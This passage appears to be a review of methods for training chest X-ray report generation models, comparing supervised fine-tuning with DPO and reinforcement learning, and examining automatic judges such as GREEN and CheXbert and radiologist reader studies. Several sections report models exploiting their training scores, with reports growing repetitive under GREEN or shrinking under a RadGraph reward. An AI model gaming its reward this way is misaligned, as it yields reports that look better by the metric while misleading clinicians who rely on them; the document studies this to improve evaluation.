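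A model that imitated the rewrites perfectly would therefore still produce about 1.17 such lines per report. The SFT model produced 1.28, so it may simply have imitated its training data. The keyword list overcounts somewhat because "lower" also matches "left lower lobe", but both figures come from the same list.

However, the starting model produced far fewer references than radiologists do. It averaged 1.34 lines with references per report on the test studies, while the original reports averaged 3.43. If SFT on the rewrites had kept that proportion, the model's count would have fallen to about 0.5. It did not fall that far, perhaps because the SFT model's reports were longer, which would raise the count per report even if a smaller share of the lines contained references. Banerjee and colleagues do not give the lengths.

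DPO used the same rewrites for its chosen reports, but the DPO models produced only 0.28 to 0.42 references per report, compared with 1.17 in the rewrites. SFT trains a model to reproduce the chosen reports, whereas DPO trains it on the difference between them and the rejected reports, which averaged 2.95 references, so nothing in the DPO loss holds the rate at 1.17.

The experiment is good evidence that a contrast can make up for imperfect cleaning, which matters because most cleaning is imperfect. It is weak evidence that SFT would fail on clean reports, because Banerjee and colleagues did not test SFT on them. They could have used their keyword list to delete the sentences that the cleaning had missed, then repeated the SFT run. They also did not try SFT followed by DPO, although one method improved accuracy and the other removed references.

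### Ranking a model's own reports

*CheXalign* (Hein, Chen and colleagues, 2024) repeats the missing-penalty argument almost word for word. It cites the OPT-350M pilot as evidence that SFT may be insufficient, because it makes bad completions more likely along with good ones. The paper does not check whether this happens with X-ray reports, as neither the main text nor the appendix tracks the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected reports. The argument therefore still depends on a small chat model trained on dialogue.

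They contributed a way to make preference pairs without new input from radiologists. For each training image, they sampled four reports from a model already trained with SFT. A scoring program compared each report with the radiologist's, and the highest- and lowest-scoring reports became the chosen and rejected completions. They made one set of pairs using GREEN scores and another using BERTScore.

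They applied five preference methods to CheXagent, an 8-billion-parameter model, using 80,000 training images. They also applied DPO to its stronger successor, CheXagent-2, which has 3 billion parameters, using about 148,000. The table gives an average of four CheXbert scores on the MIMIC-CXR test set:

| Training | Pairs ranked by GREEN | Pairs ranked by BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| CheXagent, SFT only | 47.9 | 47.9 |
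| CheXagent + DPO | 51.4 | 53.7 |
| CheXagent + DPO with a length term | 48.1 | 53.0 |
| CheXagent + IPO | 49.3 | 53.8 |
| CheXagent + KTO | 51.7 | 54.6 |
| CheXagent + ORPO | 51.5 | 53.1 |
| CheXagent-2, SFT only | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| CheXagent-2 + DPO | 56.4 | 55.0 |

Every method improved CheXagent, and the judge mattered more than the method. The judge with no medical knowledge unexpectedly did better than GREEN, which Hein and colleagues suggest the models had learned to exploit. GREEN did better on CheXagent-2, but that model's gains were small, and only one of the four scores in the average, the micro average over all 14 labels, improved significantly. Average performance on six other X-ray tasks, such as answering questions about an image, hardly changed.

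After DPO on pairs ranked by BERTScore, CheXagent-2's average did not change, but its F1 score fell from 0.28 to 0.07 for pneumonia and from 0.24 to 0.13 for consolidation. With pairs ranked by GREEN, the pneumonia score rose to 0.33. BERTScore compares whole texts, so it may change very little when a report leaves out one important word.

Part of CheXagent's larger gain may come from how the researchers generated the test reports. They sampled from CheXagent at a temperature of 1.0, which occasionally picks an unlikely token, whereas CheXagent-2 always took its most likely next token. Preference optimisation tends to concentrate probability on likely text. If that helped CheXagent, lowering the SFT model's temperature might have produced some of the improvement from 47.9 to 54.6 without preference optimisation. Hein and colleagues did not run that baseline.

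A radiologist also marked up reports on three test cases. In one, CheXagent-2 described the lungs as clear except for one opacity and missed the fluid around both lungs. Both DPO versions corrected this, but their reports still described parts of the chest as "stable", which again refers to an earlier exam the model had not seen. Training on pairs ranked for overall quality does little to remove a particular fault if the better report often has it too.

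### What the best of four samples can teach

Hein and colleagues did not run the obvious control, SFT on the best of the four samples, although they had everything they needed for it. On the training images, the chosen reports for CheXagent averaged a CheXbert score of about 65, and the rejected ones about 46. A model that fitted the chosen reports perfectly would produce reports as good as the best of four samples. The theory of SFT on winners therefore gives no reason to expect this control to fail.

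The ORPO results are weak evidence that the penalty helped. ORPO adds this penalty to the full SFT loss on the chosen reports. Hein and colleagues tried penalty weights from 0.5 to 5, and the best were 5 with GREEN as the judge and 4 with BERTScore, both far above the 0.1 that Hong and colleagues used for their best Mistral models. But a run with no penalty would have been more informative.

Neither SFT nor DPO can teach the model the parts of the judge's verdict that it can't infer from the image, because the judge saw the radiologist's report and the model does not. Suppose half of a group of images show a faint patch of fluid, but the model can't tell which half and mentions fluid in half of its samples. The judge will favour the samples that happen to be right, so the chosen reports will be much better than the rejected ones. But half of the chosen reports will still mention fluid, and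 the model can't distinguish their images from the others, so SFT on them won't change how often it mentions fluid. Under DPO, the updates that make the model more likely to mention fluid on images that show it cancel the updates that make it less likely to do so on images that don't.

### Length exploitation

When longer texts tend to get higher scores, training a model to raise the score can make its texts longer without adding content. Hein and colleagues saw this when they used GREEN both to rank the pairs and to choose the training settings. Under DPO, the average report grew from 56 to 140 words, while the radiologists' reports averaged 58. Most of the added text repeated earlier findings, either verbatim or reworded.

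In the preference pairs, CheXagent's chosen reports were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 56.3 words against 52.7, but DPO increased the length of the model's reports by 84 words. The loss rewards movement in the direction of the difference between chosen and rejected reports, whether or not the developer cares about that difference. Banerjee and colleagues' models ended up with fewer references than their chosen reports for much the same reason.

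As a correction, Hein and colleagues divide the GREEN score by the report's length relative to the radiologist's:

length-controlled GREEN = GREEN / max(length of report / length of radiologist's report, 1)

A report that scores 0.40 and is twice as long as the radiologist's gets 0.20. One that is shorter keeps its score, so there is no reward for brevity. They did not rebuild the pairs with this score, because that would have required too much computation. They used it only to choose among the settings they had already tried, which was enough to remove most of the excess:

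| CheXagent training | Words, settings chosen by GREEN | Words, settings chosen by length-controlled GREEN |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 55.8 | 55.8 |
| DPO | 140.2 | 68.7 |
| DPO with a length term | 111.5 | 53.5 |
| IPO | 100.2 | 58.0 |
| KTO | 71.3 | 55.9 |
| ORPO | 63.1 | 63.1 |

ORPO and KTO lengthened reports the least. ORPO averages log-probabilities per token, and its SFT term keeps the model close to texts of normal length. KTO's loss flattens once a completion's probability has moved far from its value under the reference model. Any of these features might explain the difference, though the paper does not test them separately.

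CheXagent-2 behaved better, even though its chosen reports were 19 per cent longer than its rejected ones. Its reports grew from 47 words to 61, closer to the radiologists' average. Hein and colleagues point out that the added length may have been a real improvement in this case, since the SFT model's reports had been too short.

### Another patient's report as the rejected completion

*Random Direct Preference Optimization for Radiography Report Generation* (Samokhin, Shirokikh et al., 2025) uses the radiologist's report on an image as the chosen completion and the report on a randomly selected other image as the rejected one. Because both reports come from the dataset, the method needs no judge, rewriting or sampling from a model, and it can use any dataset suitable for SFT.

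Using a report from another patient's image as the rejected completion has an advantage over more careful methods. Across the whole dataset, each report is chosen about as often as it is rejected, so a model can't reduce the loss by learning to favour certain wording.

Suppose β is 0.1 and the model has made patient A's report 10 nats more likely and patient B's report 10 nats less likely, whatever the image shows. The margin has grown by 20 nats on A's image, where the DPO loss is 0.13, and shrunk by 20 nats on B's image, where the loss is 2.13. The average loss is 1.13, above the initial 0.69. The model can do well on both images only by using them. In ordinary DPO on image descriptions, by contrast, a model can sometimes learn the preference from wording alone, as the Bunny experiment in mDPO showed.

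However, the contrast is often too easy or wrong. Distinguishing a patient with a breathing tube from one without takes little skill. If both patients have healthy lungs, the rejected report may be true of both images. Samokhin and colleagues argue that fully identical cases are rare, which is true of whole reports but not of single sentences.

They applied the method to five published checkpoints and scored the reports with RadCliQ, inverted so that higher is better. The score of MAIRA-2, the strongest checkpoint, rose from 0.909 to 0.932 on MIMIC-CXR and from 0.674 to 0.707 on CheXpert Plus, which comes from other clinics. The other four checkpoints also improved on both datasets, by 0.004 to 0.047. On a third dataset, IU X-Ray, whose reports follow a different style, two models improved and three got slightly worse. A radiologist compared 100 pairs of reports from one model before and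 after training, preferring the newer version in 33 cases and the older one in 7, and finding no difference in the other 60.

Samokhin and colleagues compared each model only with its own original checkpoint. Their method also trains on the correct reports for up to three more epochs, so they needed a control given the same extra training with the ordinary SFT loss. The missing control matters most for MAIRA-2, because they trained it on a collection that included new hospitals. They present one example report as an improvement in detail, but it mentions a large right-sided effusion and then a small to moderate one on the same side.

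### Separating findings from wording

A radiologist's report and a model's report on the same image differ in findings, word order, phrasing and length. DPO on such a pair may teach the model to sound like the radiologist. In *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) try to limit the contrast to the findings.

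The DPO-Clin method takes a report written by the SFT model and lists its errors against the radiologist's report: invented findings, missed findings, and findings marked present when they were absent or the reverse. GPT-4o then corrects these errors while otherwise keeping the wording. The corrected version is the chosen completion, and the original is the rejected one. A second set of pairs targets findings that the model got right with low confidence. The rejected report in these pairs replaces the correct finding with the model's second most likely answer.

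The researchers also search the training set for a similar image that the model's wrong report would correctly describe. For that image, the model's report is preferred over the original correct one. These pairs keep the useful property of random pairs but make the test much harder, because the two reports differ in only a few findings and the images look alike.

They started from two SFT models, R2GenGPT and RADAR, and compared their method with three other ways of applying DPO. The scores are macro CheXbert F1 on MIMIC-CXR:

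| Training | R2GenGPT | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 38.9 | 46.0 |
| SIMA | 39.6 | 46.4 |
| RRG-DPO | 41.5 | 47.3 |
| MMedPO | 42.0 | 47.8 |
| DPO-Clin | 43.7 | 49.0 |

Ordinary DPO on the new text pairs, without the reversed preference, scored 42.0 on R2GenGPT. About two thirds of the improvement over SFT therefore did not require the second image.

When Hu and colleagues used the radiologists' original reports as the chosen completions instead of the corrected ones, RADAR's micro CheXbert F1 was 63.8, compared with 65.4 for the full method and 62.7 for SFT. BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, was slightly higher with the original reports, so the model had learned more of the radiologists' phrasing but less of the medical content. The corrections had to be accurate. In a simpler version of the method, when GPT-4o worked without the list of errors, the F1 score fell to 61.5, below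 the SFT score.

Here too, an SFT run on the corrected reports would have been valuable. These reports differ from the model's own mainly where the model was wrong, so they should make unusually good demonstrations. Without that run, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the contrast and how much from the correction.

### Reinforcement learning with and without SFT

Reinforcement learning uses the same automatic scores, but applies them to new samples throughout training. Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, tested it with and without SFT. They began with Qwen3-VL, a general VLM with 8 billion parameters. One copy went through SFT on over a million X-ray examples, which turned it into an updated version of their model RadVLM. They then trained both copies with GRPO, drawing eight reports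 per image and using RadCliQ as the reward:

| Training | RadCliQ (lower is better) | CheXbert, micro | CheXbert, macro | GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.67 | 35.3 | 20.4 | 21.9 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 1.05 | 47.4 | 22.3 | 25.8 |
| SFT only | 1.14 | 49.0 | 30.5 | 29.1 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 0.86 | 57.0 | 33.4 | 32.7 |

Without any SFT on X-rays, reinforcement learning beat SFT on the score it was trained to improve. But it hardly changed the macro average, which weights rare and common conditions equally, whereas SFT raised it by ten points. This would make sense if a general model almost never names the rarer conditions, because reinforcement learning can't teach it from reports it never samples. Combining SFT with reinforcement learning gave the best results on every measure in the table, including GREEN, which was not part of the reward.

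Adding a written chain of reasoning before the report made no difference. With it, the final model's RadCliQ was 0.87.

The same paper contains a clear example of a preference that next-token prediction cannot express. The models also learned to draw boxes around parts of an image by writing the coordinates as text. If the correct edge is at 200, the SFT loss has no term that treats 201 as better than 900, since both are wrong tokens. After SFT, Gundersen and colleagues rewarded the overlap between the models' boxes and the correct ones, which raised accuracy from 82.1 to 84.5 per cent for anatomical regions and from 44.2 to 45.9 per cent for abnormalities. These small gains suggest that SFT had already taught the models most of what they needed, perhaps because the models could learn from many examples with slightly different boxes that neighbouring numbers are related.

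### When the reward is the wrong one

Reinforcement learning can exploit a score as readily as DPO can, and exploiting a score can shorten reports as well as lengthen them. With RadGraph-F1 as the reward, RadVLM's reports shrank from an average of 207 characters to 93, and its micro CheXbert score fell from 49.0 to 34.1. RadGraph-F1 rose only from 19.0 to 20.1, less than under any of the other three rewards, though the reward and the test used different versions of the score. Short reports can avoid errors by leaving things out, whereas training with GREEN had made CheXagent's reports repetitive. With RadCliQ as the reward, RadVLM's reports shrank only to 171 characters, and every score improved.

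Bose, Rajendran and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Alignment of Medical Vision-Language Models for Grounded Radiology Report Generation*, offer a comparison in which the choice of reward mattered much more than the choice between SFT and reinforcement learning. They worked with LLaVA-Med, an open medical VLM, and measured its F1 score for 14 conditions on MIMIC-CXR:

| Training | F1 (%) | GREEN |
|---|---|---|
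| LLaVA-Med | 50.2 | 0.08 |
| SFT | 49.8 | 0.10 |
| DPO | 50.4 | 0.11 |
| GRPO, text-similarity rewards | 51.2 | 0.13 |
| GRPO with added clinical rewards | 61.9 | 0.26 |
| The same, plus an image-matching reward | 63.7 | 0.29 |

The results in the first four rows are nearly equal. Performance jumped when Bose and colleagues added CheXbert and RadGraph scores to the reward. The F1 test measures almost the same thing as one of these rewards, so some of the increase is expected, but GREEN, which was not a reward, doubled too. In the last row, a separate, frozen model also scored how well each report matched the image.

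Training collapsed when the clinical rewards were applied at every update, and applying them very frequently pushed the model towards short, cautious phrases. They helped when applied only at intervals. Training on the image-matching reward alone did not converge. The exact figures may be unreliable, because the paper gives two different BLEU scores for the final model on MIMIC-CXR, 13.5 in one table and 24.3 in another.

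### Supervised baselines in newer work

Work from 2026 tends to treat SFT as the first of several training stages, which makes it harder to see what the later stages contribute. *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports scores after each stage, which lets readers compare the stages but not separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of longer training.

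The stages can also differ in which parts of the model they train. *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) uses SFT to update only the image encoder and the part that connects it to the language model, then uses reinforcement learning to update the whole model. An improvement in the second stage could therefore come from the reward or from training the language model. The method also gives more weight to the words that most affect CheXbert's classification of the patient's diseases. This weighting doesn't require reinforcement learning, so a developer could try it in the SFT loss, much as Shen and colleagues did for ordinary photographs.

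*Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking* (2026) includes supervised controls trained on the same 1,331 images as its reinforcement learning run. The system checks reports rather than writing them, and one part marks each of 12 findings as present or absent. After ordinary supervised training, the model marked nothing as present. In this data, findings were absent 6.35 times as often as present. As in the pneumothorax example, a model that can't tell the images apart learns to predict the average rate, here about 14 per cent for "present". If it then picks the more likely answer, it will always choose "absent".

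A second version, supervised only on the findings that the checked sentences were about, made the opposite mistake and marked all 12 findings as present every time. The researchers also specified a third version, which gives each "present" label 6.35 times the weight so that the two answers count equally overall. Each version ran only once. The first two gave the same answers whatever the image showed, so beating them does not show that a reinforcement learning model is better than a well-tuned supervised one.

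## What follows for generating clinical reports

Few of the chest X-ray experiments included controls that would separate the benefit of a preference stage from that of better data. A hospital that wants a system to draft reports must still decide what to work on first, and the loss function is often not the best choice.

### How the SFT loss weighs a mistake

Suppose a radiologist reports a pleural effusion (fluid around a lung), and the model gives "left" and "right" a probability of 0.5 each because it can't determine the side from the image. The correct word then adds 0.69 nats to the loss. If radiologists open such a sentence in 20 equally good ways, and the model gives each a probability of 0.05, the chosen opening adds 3.0 nats. The wording adds more than four times as much to the loss as the side does, but only an error about the side could lead a doctor to put a needle into the wrong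 half of the chest.

SFT can still teach the model to report the correct side. Nothing in the image predicts the wording, so over many reports the training updates towards different openings cancel, while the updates towards the correct side do not. But learning to tell left from right lowers the loss by 0.69 nats, and so does learning the hospital's house style and narrowing the 20 openings to 10, so a developer who picks a checkpoint by its held-out loss can't tell which of the two the model has learned.

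Extra inputs can make a report's wording easier to predict. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at a group of 12 hospitals that includes the radiologist's name in its prompt, which should help it predict that radiologist's habits.

Developers can also give rare but dangerous findings more weight by repeating them in the training data. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting*, Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) did this for MAIRA-X, a model from Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic. Only 7.7 per cent of the tubes and catheters in their reports were misplaced, so they included each examination with a misplaced device twice. This improved the scores for misplaced devices without changing the loss function. Misplaced devices remained a weak point, though, and Sharma and colleagues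 suggest reinforcement learning as a possible next step.

### Invented findings and missing inputs

A model given only the current X-ray still generates statements about earlier ones, and changing the loss function cannot supply the missing images. The developer can either remove the unsupported statements from the training reports or give the model what the radiologist saw.

In *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* (2022), researchers edited the reports to remove references to earlier exams. *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023) describes a simpler version of this method. The model had referred to earlier exams in 43.0 per cent of its reports. The researchers used a pattern-matching program to delete every training sentence with such a reference, then trained again. The invented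 references fell by 99.8 per cent, and the score for clinical accuracy fell by 4.0 per cent.

This is close to the run that Banerjee and colleagues left out, and it undercuts their conclusion that better data alone cannot suppress the references. The 99.8 per cent figure is probably too high, because the same program cleaned the reports and counted the remaining references, so it would have missed the same phrases both times. Some of the lost accuracy may come from deleting sentences that also described a current finding, and rewriting them instead would keep the finding.

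The alternative is to supply the earlier exam. Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues (2024), in *MAIRA-2*, built a model that takes the current front and side views, the previous front view and its report, and three sections of the current report. These give the reason for the exam, the technique and the exams used for comparison. To see what the earlier exam contributed, they tested versions of the model on 2,181 X-rays from patients who had one:

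| Earlier exam and comparison section | Reports that mention a comparison (%) | CheXbert F1, macro |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied in training and testing | 85.6 | 43.7 |
| Supplied in training, withheld in testing | 38.6 | 35.8 |
| Never supplied | 75.8 | 39.3 |

The model that never had these inputs mentioned comparisons about as often as the dataset does, 75 per cent of the time, because it had learned the average rate. The model trained with the inputs mentioned comparisons about half as often when they were missing, 38.6 per cent of the time. That is still far too often, and this model was also less accurate without the inputs than the one that had never had them. A hospital should therefore test a system separately on patients with no earlier exam.

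Bannur and colleagues suspect that the comparison section signals whether the model should write about change, while the earlier image helps it describe the change correctly. When they withheld only one of the two during testing, more than 70 per cent of reports still mentioned a comparison. Since radiologists write the comparison section as part of the report, a drafting system would have to fill it in from the hospital's records.

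The same pattern is clearer in how often the reports mention a side view. A model trained without side views or the technique section mentioned a side view in 36.1 per cent of its reports, almost exactly as often as the radiologists did. A model trained with both mentioned a side view in only 5.1 per cent of its reports when the researchers withheld both.

In *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect with the ordinary next-token loss. They trained one version of MedGemma-4B, a medical vision-language model, on single images and another on images with further views, the reason for the exam, the technique and up to two earlier studies, then tested both without the extra information. The version trained with the extra information referred to earlier exams in 10.7 per cent of findings sections, compared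 with 22.9 per cent for the version trained on single images. In impressions, the shares were 25.8 and 43.8 per cent.

Giving the model the extra information also made its reports more accurate, but little of the gain came from the earlier studies. When Kang and colleagues gave the trained model its inputs step by step, its accuracy score on findings rose by 2.8 points. The earlier studies and the comparison section added only 0.3 points, and the additional views and the technique section added most of the rest.

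Developers have yet to settle which earlier exams to supply. *TALON* (2026) points out that systems which compare pairs of exams use only a recent earlier exam, although the relevant one depends on the conclusion being drawn. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the developer of a commercial system, says that a single pass over both exams can miss subtle changes, such as a fracture that has only just become visible. The developer's system instead reads each exam independently and then compares the two readings.

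### What the automatic judges measure

Preference training also depends on a judge, and in the CheXalign experiments the choice of judge mattered more than the choice of method. GREEN is the most elaborate of the common ones. Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, trained a language model to imitate GPT-4's comparisons of 100,000 pairs of reports. It lists the findings that a generated report shares with the radiologist's, then looks for six kinds of error:

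- a false finding
- a missed finding
- a finding in the wrong place
- a finding with the wrong severity
- a comparison with an earlier exam that the radiologist did not make
- a missing comparison that the radiologist did make

The model also decides whether each error is clinically significant. The score is:

GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)

A report with four matched findings and one significant error scores 0.8. All significant errors count equally, so missing a large pneumothorax lowers the score as much as misjudging the size of an effusion. If the judge counts repeated findings as extra matches, stating the four correct findings twice raises the score to 0.89, which may be how CheXagent learned to repeat itself.

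GREEN also penalises a model for leaving out a comparison that the radiologist made, even if the model never saw the earlier exam. A model that correctly guesses that the heart is "unchanged" therefore scores better than one that makes no comparison. Developers who use GREEN to rank reports generated from a single image may be training the model to invent comparisons.

CheXbert F1 checks only 14 labels, so a report that puts an effusion on the wrong side can still get a perfect score. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*, a 2026 review, describes RadCliQ as a combination of BLEU, BERTScore, RadGraph-F1 and the similarity between CheXbert's internal representations of the generated and reference reports. A developer can't tell from the combined score which kinds of error a report contains.

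Ostmeier and colleagues tested the judges on 200 pairs of reports in which six radiologists had counted the errors. They measured agreement with the radiologists using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. GREEN reached 0.63, RadCliQ 0.61 and BERTScore 0.49. Ignoring ties, a judge at 0.63 orders about four in five pairs of reports the same way the radiologists do. The radiologists agreed with one another at 0.81.

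Preference training needs a metric that can pick the report a radiologist would prefer. Ostmeier and colleagues asked two radiologists to choose between two reports on each of 100 X-rays, and dropped the cases where the two disagreed. The metric GREEN picked the preferred report 62 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 49 to 75 per cent, so this test can't rule out that GREEN does no better than chance. GREEN matched the radiologists' choice more often when they were more confident in it.

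GREEN also did better than the older judges in later tests. In *RadEval* (2025), it was the most reliable single measure of significant errors, while reports with higher CheXbert scores tended to have more errors. No measure tracked insignificant errors. *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2026) compared the judges' scores with radiologists' assessments of 970 generated reports, 39.4 per cent of which the radiologists found admissible. The correlation was 0.70 for GREEN, 0.48 for RadCliQ and −0.13 for CheXbert, which is statistically compatible with no relationship.

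CheXbert's score over a whole test set still shows whether a model tends to find the 14 conditions. But a preference stage has to score reports one at a time, and CheXbert is unreliable on individual reports.

A newer judge, *RadMatch* (2026), also compares reports finding by finding. Its error counts reach a tau of 0.79 on the 200 pairs that Ostmeier and colleagues used. A plain count of the errors that GREEN lists had already reached 0.79, although the paper compares RadMatch with GREEN's score of 0.63. RadMatch's advantage is clearer on a harder test, where it scores 0.52, more than twice the best earlier judge's score.

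### Studies with radiologists as readers

The most informative reader study tested a model trained by next-token prediction alone. Sharma and colleagues trained MAIRA-X on almost two million examinations from the Mayo Clinic, with the patient's previous X-ray and report among its inputs. Nine of the clinic's radiologists then checked its reports and the original ones on 561 examinations, without knowing which were which. Three of them read each report. They called an error critical if it could affect the patient's care:

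| Share of reports | Original reports (%) | MAIRA-X (%) |
|---|---|---|
| With a critical error | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| With a critical error, after senior review | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| With an omission | 8.0 | 12.7 |
| With a faulty sentence | 11.0 | 12.3 |
| Needing no change | 84.6 | 79.3 |

MAIRA-X's sentences were nearly as reliable as the radiologists', and most of the gap came from what it left out. For the second row, the three most senior radiologists reviewed every case that anyone had marked as critical and decided by majority. Both rates fell, but MAIRA-X's went from 1.5 times that of the original reports to 2.6 times. Pneumothorax was involved in 18 per cent of MAIRA-X's critical errors and 7 per cent of those in the original reports.

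This is good evidence that SFT can work well when the model has the right inputs and plenty of data. Sharma and colleagues did not try adding a preference stage, so it might still help. Imitation also limits how good the reports can be. Readers found at least one error in 15 per cent of the original reports, and SFT trains the model to reproduce such errors.

For both kinds of report, in more than 80 per cent of cases, only one of the three readers noticed a given error. A judge that agreed perfectly with one radiologist would therefore often disagree with the others.

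Huang and colleagues studied radiologists who edited a model's draft reports in their daily work. They compared 11,980 X-rays read with a draft to 11,980 that the same radiologists had read before using the system. The average time per X-ray fell by 29 seconds (margin of error 21.5), from 189 to 160. Other radiologists reviewed 800 of the finished reports without knowing which had started from a draft, and found no difference in accuracy. The study was not randomised. According to the article, the developers trained the model on the hospitals' own data. The main text mentions no preference stage.

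The same system scanned its own drafts for unexpected pneumothoraxes that needed urgent attention. It caught 24 of 33, typically within 24 seconds of the exam, whereas radiologists typically took 24 minutes to alert the clinical team. In the nine cases it missed, the draft stated that there was no significant pneumothorax. Radiologists had described all but one of these as small, suspected or uncertain.

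Other studies report larger time savings. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, a prospective study from 2026, the median time per report fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds, and to 12 seconds for normal X-rays. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a review from the same year, describes a study in which reading time fell from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds and radiologists became better at spotting several findings. However, that study's corresponding author worked for the model's developer.

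Speed helps only if radiologists still check the image. Twelve seconds may be enough to approve a correct draft, but it leaves little time to notice an omission, and omissions were MAIRA-X's main weakness. Sharma and colleagues did not measure reading time or automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily.

Results can also differ a lot between hospitals. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, another review from 2026, describes a study of two chest X-ray collections. At least half the raters found the AI's report as good as the clinician's or better in 77.7 per cent of cases from one collection, but only 56.1 per cent from the other. In a larger study in the same review, readers accepted 70.5 per cent of unedited AI reports and 73.3 per cent of radiologists' reports. Rates of missed findings were also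 close, at 18.5 and 17.8 per cent.

### SFT and DPO on other clinical text

Hospitals also use language models to sort messages, summarise notes and suggest diagnoses. Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, compared SFT alone with SFT followed by DPO on these kinds of task. Each cell gives the result for Llama 3 8B first and Mistral 7B second:

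| Task | Before training | SFT | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify urinary infections by a stated rule (F1) | 0.63, 0.73 | 0.98, 0.97 | 0.95, 0.97 |
| Answer open medical exam questions (% correct) | 7, 22 | 28, 33 | 36, 40 |
| Summarise discharge notes (1–5) | 4.11, 3.93 | 4.21, 3.98 | 4.34, 4.08 |
| Decide who should answer a patient's message (F1) | 0.55, 0.49 | 0.58, 0.58 | 0.74, 0.66 |
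| Decide whether a message is urgent (F1) | 0.81, 0.88 | 0.79, 0.87 | 0.91, 0.85 |

(For Mistral's SFT score in the fourth row, the abstract gives 0.52 instead of 0.58.)

SFT was clearly enough only for the urinary infection task, where an explicit rule required the patient to have both white cells in the urine and symptoms. Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT strengthens simple word associations, while the contrast between good and bad answers lets DPO teach more complex patterns.

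The message-sorting results only weakly support this explanation. Each message had only two possible labels (doctor or medical assistant in one task, urgent or not urgent in the other), so the wrong label added no information beyond the right one, as in Feng and Yang's experiment with GPT-2. SFT also barely changed the scores on these tasks, which suggests that it had not trained the models effectively. DPO then trained them further on the same examples. Savage and colleagues did not continue SFT for the same number of steps, and doing so might have closed much of the gap.

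The exam questions are better evidence for DPO. The rejected answers were wrong options from the original multiple-choice test, so they gave the models examples of plausible mistakes, which the correct answers did not contain. Physicians graded the results, and adding DPO to SFT raised scores by 8 and 7 percentage points. The gains in summarisation are harder to interpret because GPT-4 both wrote the chosen summaries and graded the results, while a weaker model wrote the rejected ones. DPO may therefore have taught the models to write more like GPT-4.

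### Checks for a preference stage

A developer who adds a preference stage should also run SFT on the chosen reports alone. Both runs should start from the same checkpoint and make the same number of updates, each with its own tuned learning rate. If SFT alone performs as well, the benefit came from the chosen reports, not from penalising the rejected ones. The extra run adds relatively little training time. On the summarisation task, 1,000 steps took Savage and colleagues about 50 minutes with SFT and 160 with DPO.

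The developer needs to check length at the same time, because preference training has made some models' reports repetitive and others' too short. The developer can count the words and distinct findings in each report and compare both counts with those for the radiologists' reports.

Expert readers should then grade errors by their consequences. The review by Huang and colleagues defined a finding as critical if reporting it wrongly would change the patient's immediate treatment. It helps to count omissions separately from false statements, because a radiologist editing a draft can see a false sentence but has to notice an omission unaided.

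Small studies can miss critical errors because they are rare. Banerjee and colleagues had experts read 33 reports for each model, a sample that would contain about one critical error at a rate of 3 per cent. A study would need about 2,200 reports of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 3.0 and 4.6 per cent, if each report covered a different patient and had one reader. Having the same readers judge both reports on each patient can reduce this number.

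The readers should not know which reports came from the model, and the sample should include reports by radiologists, whose error rate is the relevant baseline. To measure time savings, a hospital can randomly assign radiologists to work with or without drafts. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* used random assignment with 20 radiologists. Before live use, the hospital could remove a known finding from some drafts of old cases and count how often radiologists put it back.
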